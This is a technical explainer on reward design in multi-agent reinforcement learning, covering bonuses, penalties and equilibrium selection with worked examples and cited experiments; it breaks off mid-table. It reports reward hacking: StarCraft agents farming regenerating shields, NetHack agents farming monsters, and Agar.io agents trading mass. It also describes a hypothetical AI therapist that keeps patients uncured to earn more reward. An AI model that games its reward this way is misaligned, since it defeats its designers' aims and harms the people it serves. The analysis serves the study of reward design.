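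The theorem covers only the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work, and they expect their definition to be too strict for realistic rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. For larger tasks, they offer examples as evidence. One is a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving closer to its destination and learned to circle it.

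Marklund and colleagues are mainly concerned with rewards learned from people's choices rather than set by a designer. A person who compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour will tend to prefer the one that ends in a better position. An algorithm designed as if people judged only what happens within the clip will count the value of that position as reward. For clips of a single step, they prove that the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant. They connect this to a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

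They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients start by resisting a compulsion for a short time, perhaps a minute, and work up to longer periods. A therapist rewarded for each short success could keep repeating the first exercise, because a cured patient leaves and brings no further reward.

### Shields that grow back

By default, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge rewards a team for damage, kills and victory. Damage is a natural subgoal because a team can't kill a unit without damaging it. In most battles, damage is also limited because each enemy has only so much health to lose. A battle that runs out of time counts as a loss.

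Units of one race in the game, the Protoss, also have shields that absorb damage before their health falls. Samvelyan and colleagues explain that these shields can regenerate when a unit takes no new damage, while ordinary health doesn't recover in this way. The reward counted damage to shields as well as to health, so agents could earn the bonus repeatedly from the same unit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems. In it, Samvelyan recalls that when the agents had the chance to kill a Protoss unit, they let its shields recover, damaged them again and repeated the cycle.

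Killing the enemy, like leaving the building in the exit example, earns a one-off reward but ends the chance to earn more by damaging it. The weights determine how much repeated damage makes up for forgoing the kill. DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, has its own version of the StarCraft reward, which gives one point for each point of damage dealt, minus the damage taken, plus 20 points for a kill and 200 for a victory. Under those weights, a team that can hit regenerating shields without being hit back earns the equivalent of a victory with every 200 points of damage.

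*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021) reports the effect during training. The paper tests a new algorithm, MA-Trace, on all 14 battles in the benchmark. In one battle, 3s_vs_5z, three agents control Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which are much stronger at close range. The winning tactic is to shoot, retreat when the Zealots come near and kill them one at a time. Both sides are Protoss, so the Zealots' shields grow back while the Stalkers retreat.

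After a short period of training, the agents won almost every battle. With further training on the same reward, the average return rose quickly while the win rate fell and became unstable. At the end of training, the median win rate over ten runs was 0%, compared with medians of 78% to 100% on the other 13 maps. Zawalski and colleagues attribute the fall to agents keeping the enemy alive to collect more damage reward. Lack of skill can't explain it, because the agents had already learned to win.

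Three other algorithms in their comparison, MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX, won 98% to 100% of battles on this map. It isn't clear why only MA-Trace settled on the exploit. The length of training may explain it, since the final runs lasted up to three days, or about 300 million steps. The MA-Trace agents also didn't collect both rewards by farming damage first and winning just before time ran out. The standard agents had no memory, and the observations that Samvelyan and colleagues list don't include a clock, so the agents may have had no way to tell when to stop farming. Killing five Zealots also takes a long time.

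Dharna and colleagues mention a patch for the shield exploit, but Zawalski's team still encountered it in 2021. *SMACv2* (2022) reported that algorithms had reached near-perfect performance on the original benchmark, and introduced a harder one. So the flaw in the reward didn't stop most methods from learning to win.

The same pattern appears in single-agent tasks, such as CoastRunners with its reappearing targets. Dharna and colleagues also describe a 2021 competition based on NetHack, a game in which the player must retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Success is so rare that researchers commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises with each monster killed. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels to kill monsters instead of going deeper. A bonus for delegating work to sub-agents can likewise encourage delegation that the task doesn't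 need.

Removing the bonuses doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour either. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's creators, recalls in the same collection that early StarCraft agents trained without shaping learned to run out of the area where the software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought competently. The reward was correct in the sense that the team did win. No choice of weights on damage and kills would have fixed the problem, so the designers fixed it by changing the boundary.

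### When a necessary step pays nothing

Leaving subgoals unrewarded has its own drawback, which *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) measured with a cooperative puzzle called the Laser Learning Environment. Agents of different colours move around a grid crossed by laser beams. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that others can pass, but dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. Collecting a gem or reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, while a death gives a reward of -1 and ends the episode. In the main test, four agents had to get past three lasers but received no reward for doing so.

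Molinghen and Lenaerts define zero-incentive dynamics using a graph of the task, with states as points and possible moves as arrows. A bottleneck is a smallest set of arrows whose removal would cut every path from the start to the goal. It has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its arrows gives more than the ordinary reward for a step, which is usually zero. The agents must pass through the bottleneck to reach the goal, but they get no extra reward for doing so.

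Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five algorithms on the puzzle for 4 million steps each, with 16 runs per algorithm, and none learned to complete it. Two of them, MASER and HAVEN, are designed to identify useful subgoals on their own, but they did no better than VDN, a simpler method. MASER looks for subgoals in states with a high expected return. Until the team first succeeds, the far side of a laser has no higher expected return than anywhere else, so MASER has little basis for choosing it as a subgoal. When Molinghen and Lenaerts added a reward for crossing a laser, all five algorithms solved the puzzle.

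Under these reward rules, agents probably learn early in training to avoid the lasers, before they learn that crossing them can lead to reward. An agent that explores near the lasers will sometimes die and lose a point, while an agent that blocks a beam gains nothing unless a teammate crosses and then reaches a gem or the exit. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states might get agents across at first, but such bonuses fade as the states become familiar. Molinghen and Lenaerts cite an argument by Ocana and colleagues (2023) that an agent might then forget one subtask while it learns the next.

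A second experiment tested whether the timing of the bonus matters. On a smaller map with two lasers, the team earned a reward the first time each agent crossed each laser in an episode, and received it either immediately or after a delay of one to four steps. Agents trained with the immediate reward learned a good policy much faster than agents with no crossing reward, and longer delays led to worse policies. Every delayed version gave the same number of rewards, so the difference must come from their timing.

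They also argue that the proportion of moves that earn a reward is a poor measure of a task's difficulty. In a small maze, 3 of the 101 possible moves paid a reward. Closing four unrewarded moves raised the share from 2.97% to 3.09% but made random exploration less likely to reach the exit. A designer deciding where to add bonuses should therefore look for steps that the team can't avoid and is unlikely to take by chance. In the exit example, the switch isn't such a step, because the team can leave without pressing it. A bonus for pressing it helps mainly by attracting the team to the right route, even though pressing it has no use in itself.

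The laser results come from one family of puzzles, and the agents that failed might succeed with much longer training or better exploration. But the runs with and without the crossing reward used the same puzzle and algorithms, so comparing them gives good evidence that the missing reward caused the failures.

### Paying only once

A subgoal bonus can keep its benefit without encouraging repetition if agents receive it only the first time in each episode. Suppose the switch in the exit example gives b only on the first press. Pressing it and leaving then returns 7.7 + b, while pressing it and staying returns −5 + b. Leaving is better by 12.7, however large b is. The bonus can reduce the team's task return by at most 0.2, the penalty for the two steps it takes to press the switch.

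Suppose the one-time bonuses in an episode add up to at most B. Every policy's proxy return then lies between its true return and its true return plus B, so the true return of the best policy under the proxy is at most B below the highest possible. The total from a repeatable bonus is limited only by the length of the episode.

This guarantee is useful only when B is small compared with what the task is worth. If the penalty for a hit is h = 3, the short route is best without bonuses, returning 8.5. Taking the long route and pressing the switch once returns 8.05 + b, so a one-time bonus above 0.45 makes the worse route score higher. The problem is larger when there are many subgoals and finishing the task ends the chance to collect their bonuses. Suppose a side wing contains ten switches that each give a bonus of 2, and the team has time either to press them all or to reach the exit. Pressing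 them all earns 20, more than reaching the exit, even though each switch gives its bonus only once.

The agents also need a record of which bonuses they have already collected. Otherwise, the same action in an apparently identical situation sometimes earns a bonus and sometimes doesn't, and the algorithm can only learn the average. Molinghen and Lenaerts therefore added a record of the lasers each agent had crossed to that agent's input. In a team, the record may also need to include what other agents have done. If one agent presses a switch out of sight of its partner, the partner may cross the building to press it again and receive no bonus.

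Designers must also decide whether to give a one-time bonus once per team or once per agent. The laser experiment rewarded each agent's first crossing, which makes sense because every agent has to cross. If a switch opens a door for everyone, the same rule would encourage each agent to press it, although one press is enough.

Some subgoals are measured in amounts, so the designer has to decide what counts as new progress. In StarCraft, the designer could reward damage only when it brings an enemy's combined health and shields below their lowest level so far. The team would then gain nothing by letting the shields recover, because it would have to remove the same points again before earning more reward. The total damage reward for each enemy could never exceed the health and shields that enemy started with.

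In a task that never ends, a bonus paid only once would not affect the long-run average reward, so the agent must be able to earn it again. In Marklund's three-state example, the bonus could become available again each time the agent reaches the goal. With a bonus of 2 on top of the subgoal's reward of −1, an agent that always moves would then still average 0.66 per step. An agent that stayed at the subgoal would collect the bonus once and lose 1 on every later step.

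A one-time bonus rewards an event even if its effect doesn't last. If an agent opens a door and later lets it close, it keeps the bonus, and only the task reward can give it a reason to reopen the door. Potential-based shaping instead takes back the reward when the team loses the progress that earned it.

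## Penalties for hazards and failed coordination

A penalty can make agents stop acting altogether, even when it is far too small to make inaction the best policy. Agents first encounter the penalty when they and their partners still act more or less at random, so they incur it often and earn few rewards.

### How a penalty stops exploration

In the exit example, one of the two routes out of the building scores best up to a penalty of h = 268 per hit. An untrained team knows neither route. Suppose that moving at random takes it to the exit in 2% of episodes and causes 0.6 hits on average. Moving at random uses nearly as many steps as staying put, so its advantage over staying put is about

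0.02 × 10 − 0.6h = 0.2 − 0.6h

This is negative once h exceeds about 1/3. Counting the steps saved in the few successful episodes could raise that threshold to 0.48 at most. At h = 10, moving at random returns about −10.8 and staying put returns −5. A team that compares only these two options learns to stay put, although the long route would return 7.9.

The thresholds 1/3 and 268 come from the same calculation. Moving earns more than staying put as long as h is less than the extra reward from moving, before hit penalties, divided by the expected number of hits. The table also includes a partly trained team that reaches the exit in 30% of episodes, again ignoring saved steps.

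| Way of moving | Advantage over staying put, before hits | Expected hits | Moving is better if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Partly trained | 3 | 0.4 | 7.5 |
| Short route every time | 14.4 | 0.3 | 48 |
| Long route every time | 13.4 | 0.05 | 268 |

A team can therefore tolerate a larger penalty as it improves. A penalty of 5 would stop the untrained team but not the partly trained one.

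Whether the damage is permanent depends on the algorithm. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the value of each action assuming that the agent takes the best known actions afterward, and it usually keeps trying some actions at random. In small tasks where agents see the whole state, it finds the best policy given unlimited experience, so a penalty only delays learning. But the delay can easily outlast training. If the team reaches the exit once in 50 episodes when every action is random, it will get there far less often when only one action in 20 is random.

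### Actions that need a partner

Agents that learn together may fail to find the best joint behaviour even with unlimited experience. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) gives the example of two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal. They can catch it together, but a hunter who attacks alone risks serious injury. While both hunters act at random, most attacks are lone attacks, so both learn to hold back. This problem is called relative overgeneralisation. Each agent judges an action by its average result over whatever its partners happen to do, so an action that belongs to the best joint behaviour looks worse than a safe one. The same problem can occur in the stag hunt.

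Suppose a capture pays 10, a lone attempt costs p, and holding back pays nothing. If the partner joins in with probability q, an attempt has an expected reward of

10q − p(1 − q)

This is positive only if q is greater than p/(10 + p). When p = 2, the partner must join more than one-sixth of the time.

That calculation assumes that a hunter who holds back loses nothing. When the team shares its reward, that hunter also loses p whenever the partner attacks alone, so holding back has an expected reward of −pq. Attacking is then better if q is above p/(10 + 2p), which is 1/7 when p = 2. *UneVEn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) derives this second condition for a small two-hunter game, apart from a term for future rewards.

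| Penalty for a lone attempt (p) | Partner must join more often than, if holding back is free | Partner must join more often than, if the team shares the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 9% | 8% |
| 2 | 17% | 14% |
| 5 | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 91% | 48% |

Gupta and colleagues point out that with a shared penalty, attacking is worthwhile whenever the partner attacks more than half the time, however large the penalty is.

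If q starts below the threshold, each hunter learns to attack less, which gives the other even less reason to attack, whereas both learn to attack more if q starts above it. A small change in p can therefore determine whether the team learns to hunt. The penalty doesn't change the best joint policy, though, because hunters who always attack together never incur it.

### Penalty sweeps in predator-prey games

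Böhmer and colleagues tested this with eight hunters and eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid. Each hunter sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. If two hunters next to the same prey choose "catch" in the same step, the team earns 10, and the prey and both hunters leave the grid. If a hunter tries alone, the team loses p. Eight hunters can make at most four captures, so the highest possible return is 40.

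In the paper that introduced DCG, each method was trained eight times at each of several penalties. With no penalty, VDN, a simple and widely used algorithm, did as well as DCG. VDN became less reliable as the penalty rose and failed completely at 1.5, while DCG still reached the best return. At a penalty of 2, three standard methods (VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning) ended with a return of 0, which is what a team earns if it never attempts a capture.

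The simple threshold doesn't predict these results exactly. At p = 1.5, a partner needs to join only about 12% of the time. A partner next to the same prey has at most five available actions, so if it chose at random, it would join at least 20% of the time. But partners are often out of reach, and they join less often once they start learning to avoid failed attempts.

Much smaller penalties can do the same damage when a capture needs more partners. Gupta and colleagues used a predator-prey game in which eight hunters pursue three prey, and at least three hunters must act together to earn a reward of 1. They trained each method six times at penalties of 0.004, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016. VDN solved the game with no penalty and still worked at 0.004, but it failed at the three larger penalties.

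These penalties are small, but a hunter now needs two partners to join at once. If each joins independently with probability q, and holding back carries no penalty, an attempt has a positive expected reward only if q² is above p/(1 + p). At p = 0.016, each partner must join more than about one time in eight. In a game where a capture needs only two hunters and gives a reward of 10, the penalty would have to be about 1.4 to require the same probability from the single partner. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on how many agents must cooperate, as well as on its size relative to the reward.

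The same problem can appear in StarCraft, depending on the weights. The default reward in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge has no penalty for losing one's own units, and Gupta and colleagues say that its designers left this out deliberately, with QMIX in mind. When Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for damage to the team's own units and for their deaths, VDN and QMIX still solved nearly all the battles at a weight of 0.5. Both failed in many battles when the weight was 1, at which losses on either side count equally, and one of those battles is classed as easy by the benchmark. A designer who wants a cautious army might well choose a weight of 1 and could wrongly conclude that the battle is too hard to win.

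### Why VDN and QMIX fail

VDN estimates a utility for each action an agent can take, and treats the value of a joint action as the sum of the agents' utilities. Each agent can then choose its best action without knowing what the others will choose. But a sum can't represent a case where catching is good only when the partner catches too. If one hunter's attempt lowers the sum by 2, attempts by both must lower it by 4. When agents explore independently, the best-fitting sum credits catching with its advantage averaged over the partner's actions. This leads to the shared-penalty threshold in the table above.

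QMIX combines the utilities more flexibly, but it requires that raising one agent's utility never lowers the team's estimated value. An agent's ranking of its own actions therefore can't depend on what its partner does. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that QMIX can choose the wrong joint action even if it is given the true value of every joint action.

For example, suppose two hunters each choose between left, right and catch, with 10 for a capture and −20 for a lone attempt. Of the nine joint actions, one is worth 10, four are worth −20 and four are worth 0. QMIX can fit these values in different ways:

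- If it ranks catching highest, it can't value a lone attempt below no attempt. The best it can do is to value all eight of those joint actions at −10, which gives a total squared error of 8 × 10² = 800.
- If it ranks catching lowest, it can get the four zeros right and value the other five joint actions at their average, −14. The total squared error is then 24² + 4 × 6² = 720.

The wrong ranking fits better, so the hunters don't learn to attack together. This example needs a penalty of 20 because all nine joint actions count equally in it. In real training, a joint action counts in proportion to how often the agents take it, and joint attacks are rare. At a penalty of 2, a ranking that puts catching lowest fits better than one that puts it highest once each hunter attacks less than about 5% of the time.

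### What later algorithms solve

The results for VDN and QMIX date from 2020 to 2022, and several methods have since solved at least the easier games. DCG adds a payoff for each pair of agents that depends on both their actions. This lets it represent the value of attacking together, but the agents must exchange messages to choose their actions. DCG was reliable only when every pair had its own payoff. When Böhmer and colleagues gave payoffs to only some pairs, some runs came close to the best return and others ended at 0. They suggest that in the failed runs, pairs of hunters without their own payoff made the early captures, and the team then stopped trying to capture prey.

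Weighted QMIX keeps QMIX's simple rule for choosing actions but changes how it fits values. One version gives more weight to joint actions whose value it currently underestimates, since one of them might be the best. The weights apply to estimation errors and don't change the reward. With eight hunters and a penalty of 2, both versions that Rashid and colleagues tested solved the game. QPLEX still failed even though it can represent any joint values, so that ability isn't enough if the agents seldom experience the right joint action.

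Gupta and colleagues found that Weighted QMIX solved their three-hunter game at a penalty of 0.004 but failed at the three higher penalties. In *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trace such failures to the method's approximations. The ideal version would search every joint action for the best one, but this is rarely practical, so the usable versions rely on QMIX's restricted estimates and can emphasise the wrong joint actions. Huang and colleagues instead train a separate network to pick out candidates for the best joint action. They prove that the candidates include the best joint action if that network's estimates become accurate, and they report better results than earlier methods on harder predator-prey games. The proof doesn't show that the hunters will try enough joint attacks for the estimates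 to become accurate.

### Starting with a small penalty

A designer can also change the weights during training without changing the algorithm. *CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) trains agents first with a reduced penalty, then with the full one. If the agents still fail under the full penalty, the method uses a starting penalty closer to it.

This can work because of the threshold. With no penalty, attacking never looks worse than holding back, so the hunters learn to attack together. By the time the penalty is added, each hunter has a partner who nearly always joins, so attacking is worthwhile even if the penalty is high.

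Shi and colleagues carry over both the learned value estimates and the stored experience from the first stage. Without the stored experience, early failures under the new penalty could quickly undo what the agents have learned. When they left out the stored experience, the method did worse in both predator-prey games they tested.

They tested the method on QMIX with five runs per setting. For predator-prey and StarCraft, the starting penalty was zero.

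| Game | Full penalty | QMIX | Weighted QMIX | QMIX with CURO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hunters, two per capture | 2 | Failed | Solved | Solved |
| 16 hunters, three per capture | 2 | Failed | Failed | Solved |
| Four StarCraft battles | Own losses weighted 1 | Failed in all | Won in one | Won nearly always in all |

The penalty for losses also had its intended effect on the StarCraft agents. Compared with QMIX agents trained without it, they lost fewer units in three battles and took less damage in the fourth, while still winning nearly every time.

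Shi and colleagues found similar problems in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions by their estimated values. In four simulated robots, each controlled by several agents, they multiplied the penalty for moving backwards by 30 or 100. Starting training at the ordinary penalty instead of the multiplied one greatly improved the results of one algorithm, HATRPO, on all four robots. Another algorithm, HAPPO, had less trouble with the large penalty and gained less from the lower starting penalty.

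The method works only if the designer can identify and reduce a penalty term, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. It can also teach the wrong behaviour first. In the exit example, a team that starts with h = 0 learns the short route, and if h passes 48 before the team has found the long route, the team will stop leaving. The hunters don't have this problem, because attacking together is the best behaviour at every penalty.

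### Learning several sets of weights at once

Gupta and colleagues' method, UneVEn, learns the target task together with related tasks that have the same events but different weights, without needing a fixed sequence of penalties. For each action, it estimates how often each event, such as a capture or a failed attempt, will follow. Multiplying these estimates by any set of weights and adding the results gives the action's value under those weights, just as the expected counts N_k determine a policy's return.

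Early in training, the method randomly samples sets of reward weights near the target weights. Some sets have a smaller penalty, so the agents can solve those versions of the task sooner. In the more reliable variant, the agents often act on whichever set currently has the highest estimated value, which tends to be one they have already solved. They therefore attack together more often, which helps them learn the target task. As training continues, they act on the target weights more often, and eventually only on those.

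UneVEn solved the three-hunter game at all four penalties. A version that learned the related tasks but always acted on the target weights failed at the higher penalties. This suggests that UneVEn benefits mainly from exploring with the behaviour that easier weights produce.

Gupta and colleagues also trained agents at a penalty of 0.004 and tested them at 0.2 and 0.5 without further training. UneVEn agents succeeded because they could apply the new weights to event estimates they already had. The other methods that had solved the game at 0.004 did badly because that penalty was too low to teach their agents to avoid failed attempts. However, UneVEn requires the designer to know the events and their target weights, and each extra reward term adds to what must be learned.

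### Penalties in a simulated factory

Penalties can slow learning even when no action needs a partner. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) studied a simulated factory in which each agent carries an item around a 5-by-5 grid of machines. The agent has 50 steps to visit the right machines for its item and then go to the exit. It earns 1 for each completed task and loses 0.1 per step. Ritz and colleagues added penalties for breaking the factory's rules and trained ten sets of networks for each setting.

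With four agents, the effect of a penalty depended on the rule it enforced. A penalty for leaving the marked paths reduced violations and had no effect on speed. A penalty for collisions slowed learning only when it was large. A penalty for using the wrong machine made the agents take longer to finish, and larger penalties delayed them more. This may be because agents need to try machines to learn which ones complete a task, whereas they can learn to avoid collisions without giving up anything useful.

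With eight agents, applying all the penalties from the start reduced violations but made the agents slower under all three algorithms tested. Ritz and colleagues then introduced some of the penalties later, after 2,000 and 3,000 of the 5,000 training episodes. With this schedule, independent Q-learning agents finished almost as fast as agents trained without the rule penalties and broke almost as few rules as agents penalised from the start. VDN agents also broke few rules, but adding penalties partway through disrupted their learning, and they finished only slightly faster than VDN agents penalised from the start.

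The clearest failure involved an emergency signal that required agents to freeze. The penalty for ignoring it was 1, equal to the reward for completing a task. Six agents penalised from the start learned to obey the signal but didn't finish their work within 50 steps. When the penalty began halfway through training, the agents obeyed the signal and finished their work. The delay may not fully explain the improvement, because Ritz and colleagues also raised the rate of random exploration whenever they changed the penalties. A designer can also replace the fixed penalty with a constraint that limits violations.

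### When penalties are too small

When an agent has little to learn from except penalties, shrinking them can do harm. In *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020) trained a simulated robot arm that received a penalty of 1 on every step until it reached its goal. Extra penalties at random moments before the goal raised its success rate up to a point, but further penalties lowered it. Unlike a penalty for a failed capture, these penalties don't specifically discourage attempts, because the arm receives them for not having finished. The evidence is thin because they trained each setting with only one random seed.

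Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, ran a larger test in a simulated computer network. A single learning agent defends the network against a scripted attacker, either B-line, which knows the network's layout, or Meander, which has to explore it. The agent loses 0.1, 1 or 10 points, depending mainly on which machine the attacker has reached and what it does there. Bates and colleagues changed the penalties used in training, trained 15 agents per setting and scored all of them on the original penalties.

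| Penalties in training | Average score against B-line | Average score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 10 (original) | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| 0.01, 0.1, 1 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| 1, 10, 100 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| 0.1, 10, 100 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

The scores are for episodes of 100 steps. Against B-line, the differences in final score were not statistically significant, though agents with the smallest penalties took longer to learn.

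Dividing every penalty by 10 severely hurt performance against Meander. The ratios between the penalties stayed the same, so the best policy did too, and the agent must have had more trouble learning it. Bates and colleagues suggest that small, rare penalties gave the agent too weak a signal. They used the same algorithm settings throughout, so adjusting them might have recovered some of the lost performance.

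The last row is harder to interpret because the uneven scaling changes the ratios between penalties, and so possibly the best policy. Under the original rules, the defender loses 1 point for restoring a machine to its original state, ten times the smallest penalty. Under the uneven scaling, it loses 10 points, 100 times the smallest penalty. The defender may therefore have learned to leave the attacker in control of minor machines, which would be a sensible response to the new weights even though it scored badly on the original ones.

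## Which joint behaviour the agents settle on

A game can have several Nash equilibria, and the reward weights influence which one the agents reach. A penalty can determine which one they reach even if they wouldn't incur it in any equilibrium. When agents have separate rewards, a heavier penalty can fail to reduce the behaviour it punishes, because the other agents adjust to it.

### The stag hunt

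In the stag hunt, a hunter who chooses stag alone does badly. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, studied how the size of that loss affects learning. They write the payoffs as follows:

- both choose stag: each gets a = 4;
- both choose hare: each gets d = 1;
- only one chooses stag: that hunter gets c, and the other gets b = 3.

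When c is below 1, it is still an equilibrium for the hunters to both choose stag or both choose hare. Nobody hunts stag alone in either equilibrium, so c doesn't affect what the hunters earn once they have settled on one.

It has a large effect on where they settle. If the partner chooses stag with probability q, stag pays more than hare only when

4q + c(1 − q) > 3q + (1 − q)

which means that q must be above (1 − c)/(2 − c). At c = −10, this threshold is 11/12. Policy-gradient training moves a hunter's probabilities in whatever direction raises the expected reward, so it favours stag when the partner is above the threshold and hare when the partner is below it.

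Tang and colleagues' first theorem assumes that each hunter's initial probability of choosing stag is drawn evenly between 0 and 1. If a − b = ε(d − c) for some ε between 0 and 1, the probability that training ends with both hunting stag is at most

(2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²)

The threshold is 1/(1 + ε). If both hunters start below it, both move towards hare and never reverse. The bound is the probability that at least one hunter starts above the threshold.

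| Payoff for hunting stag alone (c) | ε | Partner must choose stag more often than | Upper bound on reaching stag | Chance with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1/6 | 86% | 27% | 4% |
| −10 | 1/11 | 92% | 16% | 1.4% |
| −100 | 1/101 | 99% | 2% | 0.02% |

The last column shows that the bound is loose. When the hunters follow the exact gradient in small steps, the gap between their probabilities shrinks, so they reach the stag only if their starting probabilities average more than the threshold t, which happens with probability 2(1 − t)². Tang and colleagues trained hunters with PPO, a standard algorithm, ten times at each of several values of c. The hunters rarely reached the stag, and did so less often as c fell.

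The threshold depends only on the ratio of a − b to d − c, so a designer can also lower it by raising a, the reward for a joint capture. At c = −10, raising a from 4 to 14 lowers the threshold from 92% to 50%.

### Training on altered rewards

Since the weights can keep agents away from a good equilibrium, other weights may lead them to it. Tang and colleagues turned this into a method called reward randomisation, which has four steps:

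1. Keep the events that the reward terms record, and draw many random sets of weights.
2. Train a separate pair of agents on each altered reward.
3. Score all the pairs on the original reward.
4. Take the best pair and train it further on the original reward.

The last step, fine-tuning, is needed because behaviour that is stable under the altered reward may not be stable under the original one. PPO also uses a network that predicts returns, and after the switch back to the original reward, its predictions still reflect the altered weights. Tang's team therefore retrain only this network for a while before updating the policies.

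The paper's second theorem shows that if a, b, c and d in the stag hunt are each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance that at least one of N pairs learns to hunt stag is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. Ten pairs are enough for a chance above 99%. At c = −100, repeated training on the original payoffs would need at least 234 attempts for a chance above 99%, given the upper bound on each attempt's success rate. The method works so well here partly because many of the random games aren't stag hunts. In a quarter of them, a is above b and c is above d, so stag is the better choice whatever the partner does.

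That guarantee doesn't extend to larger games, where Tang and colleagues ran experiments instead, with three training runs per setting. In Monster-Hunt, two agents move around a 5-by-5 grid with two apples and a monster that chases the nearer agent. An agent gains 2 points for an apple and loses 2 for meeting the monster alone. If the agents catch the monster together, each gains 5. Agents trained with reward randomisation consistently learned to hunt together and earned much more reward than agents trained with six other methods, including three built to improve exploration or find varied behaviour. Weights of 5 for a joint catch and 0 for both apples and meeting the monster alone were among those that led to joint hunting. Some pairs learned to stand together on one square and wait for the monster. After fine-tuning, the agents met first and then walked towards it together, which was faster.

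In Escalation, another grid game, the penalty for continuing alone grows as cooperation continues. Two agents earn 1 each whenever they both step on a lit square, and then a neighbouring square lights up. If one leaves after L joint steps, the other loses 0.9L. Ignoring later rewards, continuing is worthwhile only if the partner continues with probability above 0.9L/(1 + 0.9L), which is 47% after one step and 90% after ten. Stopping together after any number of steps is an equilibrium. When Tang and colleagues set the penalty to zero, the agents learned to continue throughout the episode. This is also the best behaviour under the original penalty, so the agents needed no fine-tuning.

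The largest test used a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents can surround small scripted cells together, but the larger agent can then eat its partner. Tang and colleagues varied two weights: the bonus for eating the partner, and how far the agents share their rewards. In the standard version, where an agent loses reward when it loses mass, the improvement was small. Reward randomisation with fine-tuning earned 4.3, compared with 3.8 for training a population of agents on the original reward. In a version with no penalty for losing mass, the difference was much larger:

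| Training method | Average reward | Joint hunts per episode | Times one agent ate part of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population trained on the original reward | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Original reward plus a novelty bonus | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| No bonus for eating the partner | 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| The same agents after fine-tuning | 8.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Some of this gain comes from a loophole. An agent earns reward for eating its partner's mass, while the partner loses no reward, so the two can pass mass back and forth and collect the reward each time. Tang and colleagues describe agents that hunt together and then take turns sacrificing part of themselves. The StarCraft agents exploited a similar repeatable bonus when they let enemy shields recover. Scoring the candidates on the original reward finds equilibria that score highly, but it doesn't show whether the behaviour is what the task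 was meant to produce.

The method also needs a way to rank equilibria. In all these games, every equilibrium that Tang and colleagues found gave both agents the same reward, so they could pick the one with the highest reward. If one equilibrium favours the first agent and another favours the second, the designer has to decide how to compare them.

Changing the learning rule can also change which equilibrium agents reach. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, used updates in which each agent takes into account how its current behaviour will affect what its partner learns. They measured the basin of attraction of joint stag hunting, which is the set of starting policies from which training leads there. With the same payoffs, the basin covered 27.0% of the starting points they tried under ordinary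 policy gradient and 42.6% under the new updates.

The benefit was far less clear with neural networks. In Forced Coordination, an Overcooked kitchen, at least half of the 25 runs with each learning rule ended with a return of zero. The rule with the highest average ranked first only because one run reached 117. On this evidence, changing the reward during training is the more dependable way to steer agents in larger games, though neither method has been tested broadly.

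### When a larger fine doesn't reduce violations

When a team shares a single return, a harsher penalty never increases the number of penalised events under the best policy. But if agents have separate rewards, the agent that enforces the rule can also respond to the penalty. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to check.

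Suppose a carrier robot can save time by cutting through a restricted aisle, which is worth g = 2. A patrol robot can check the aisle at a cost of k = 1, and it earns r = 4 for each violation it finds. The carrier then pays a fine of p. The payoffs are:

| | Patrol checks | Patrol doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier cuts through | Carrier 2 − p, patrol 3 | Carrier 2, patrol 0 |
| Carrier keeps out | Carrier 0, patrol −1 | Carrier 0, patrol 0 |

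If the fine is above 2, no pair of fixed choices is stable. When the carrier cuts through, the patrol does better by checking. When the patrol checks, the carrier does better by keeping out. The patrol can then stop checking to avoid the penalty for it, which gives the carrier a reason to cut through again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) states the general result that the game's only equilibrium has both players choosing at random, so some violations always remain.

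In that equilibrium, each player must be indifferent between its two actions, since otherwise it would always take the better one. Let x be the probability of a violation and y the probability of a check. The carrier is indifferent when

g − py = 0, so y = g/p

and the patrol is indifferent when

rx − k = 0, so x = k/r

The fine appears only in the formula for how often the patrol checks. Raising the fine lowers that frequency by exactly enough to leave the carrier's incentive unchanged.

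| Fine (p) | Trips with a check | Trips with a violation | Violations caught (share of trips) | Violations missed (share of trips) |
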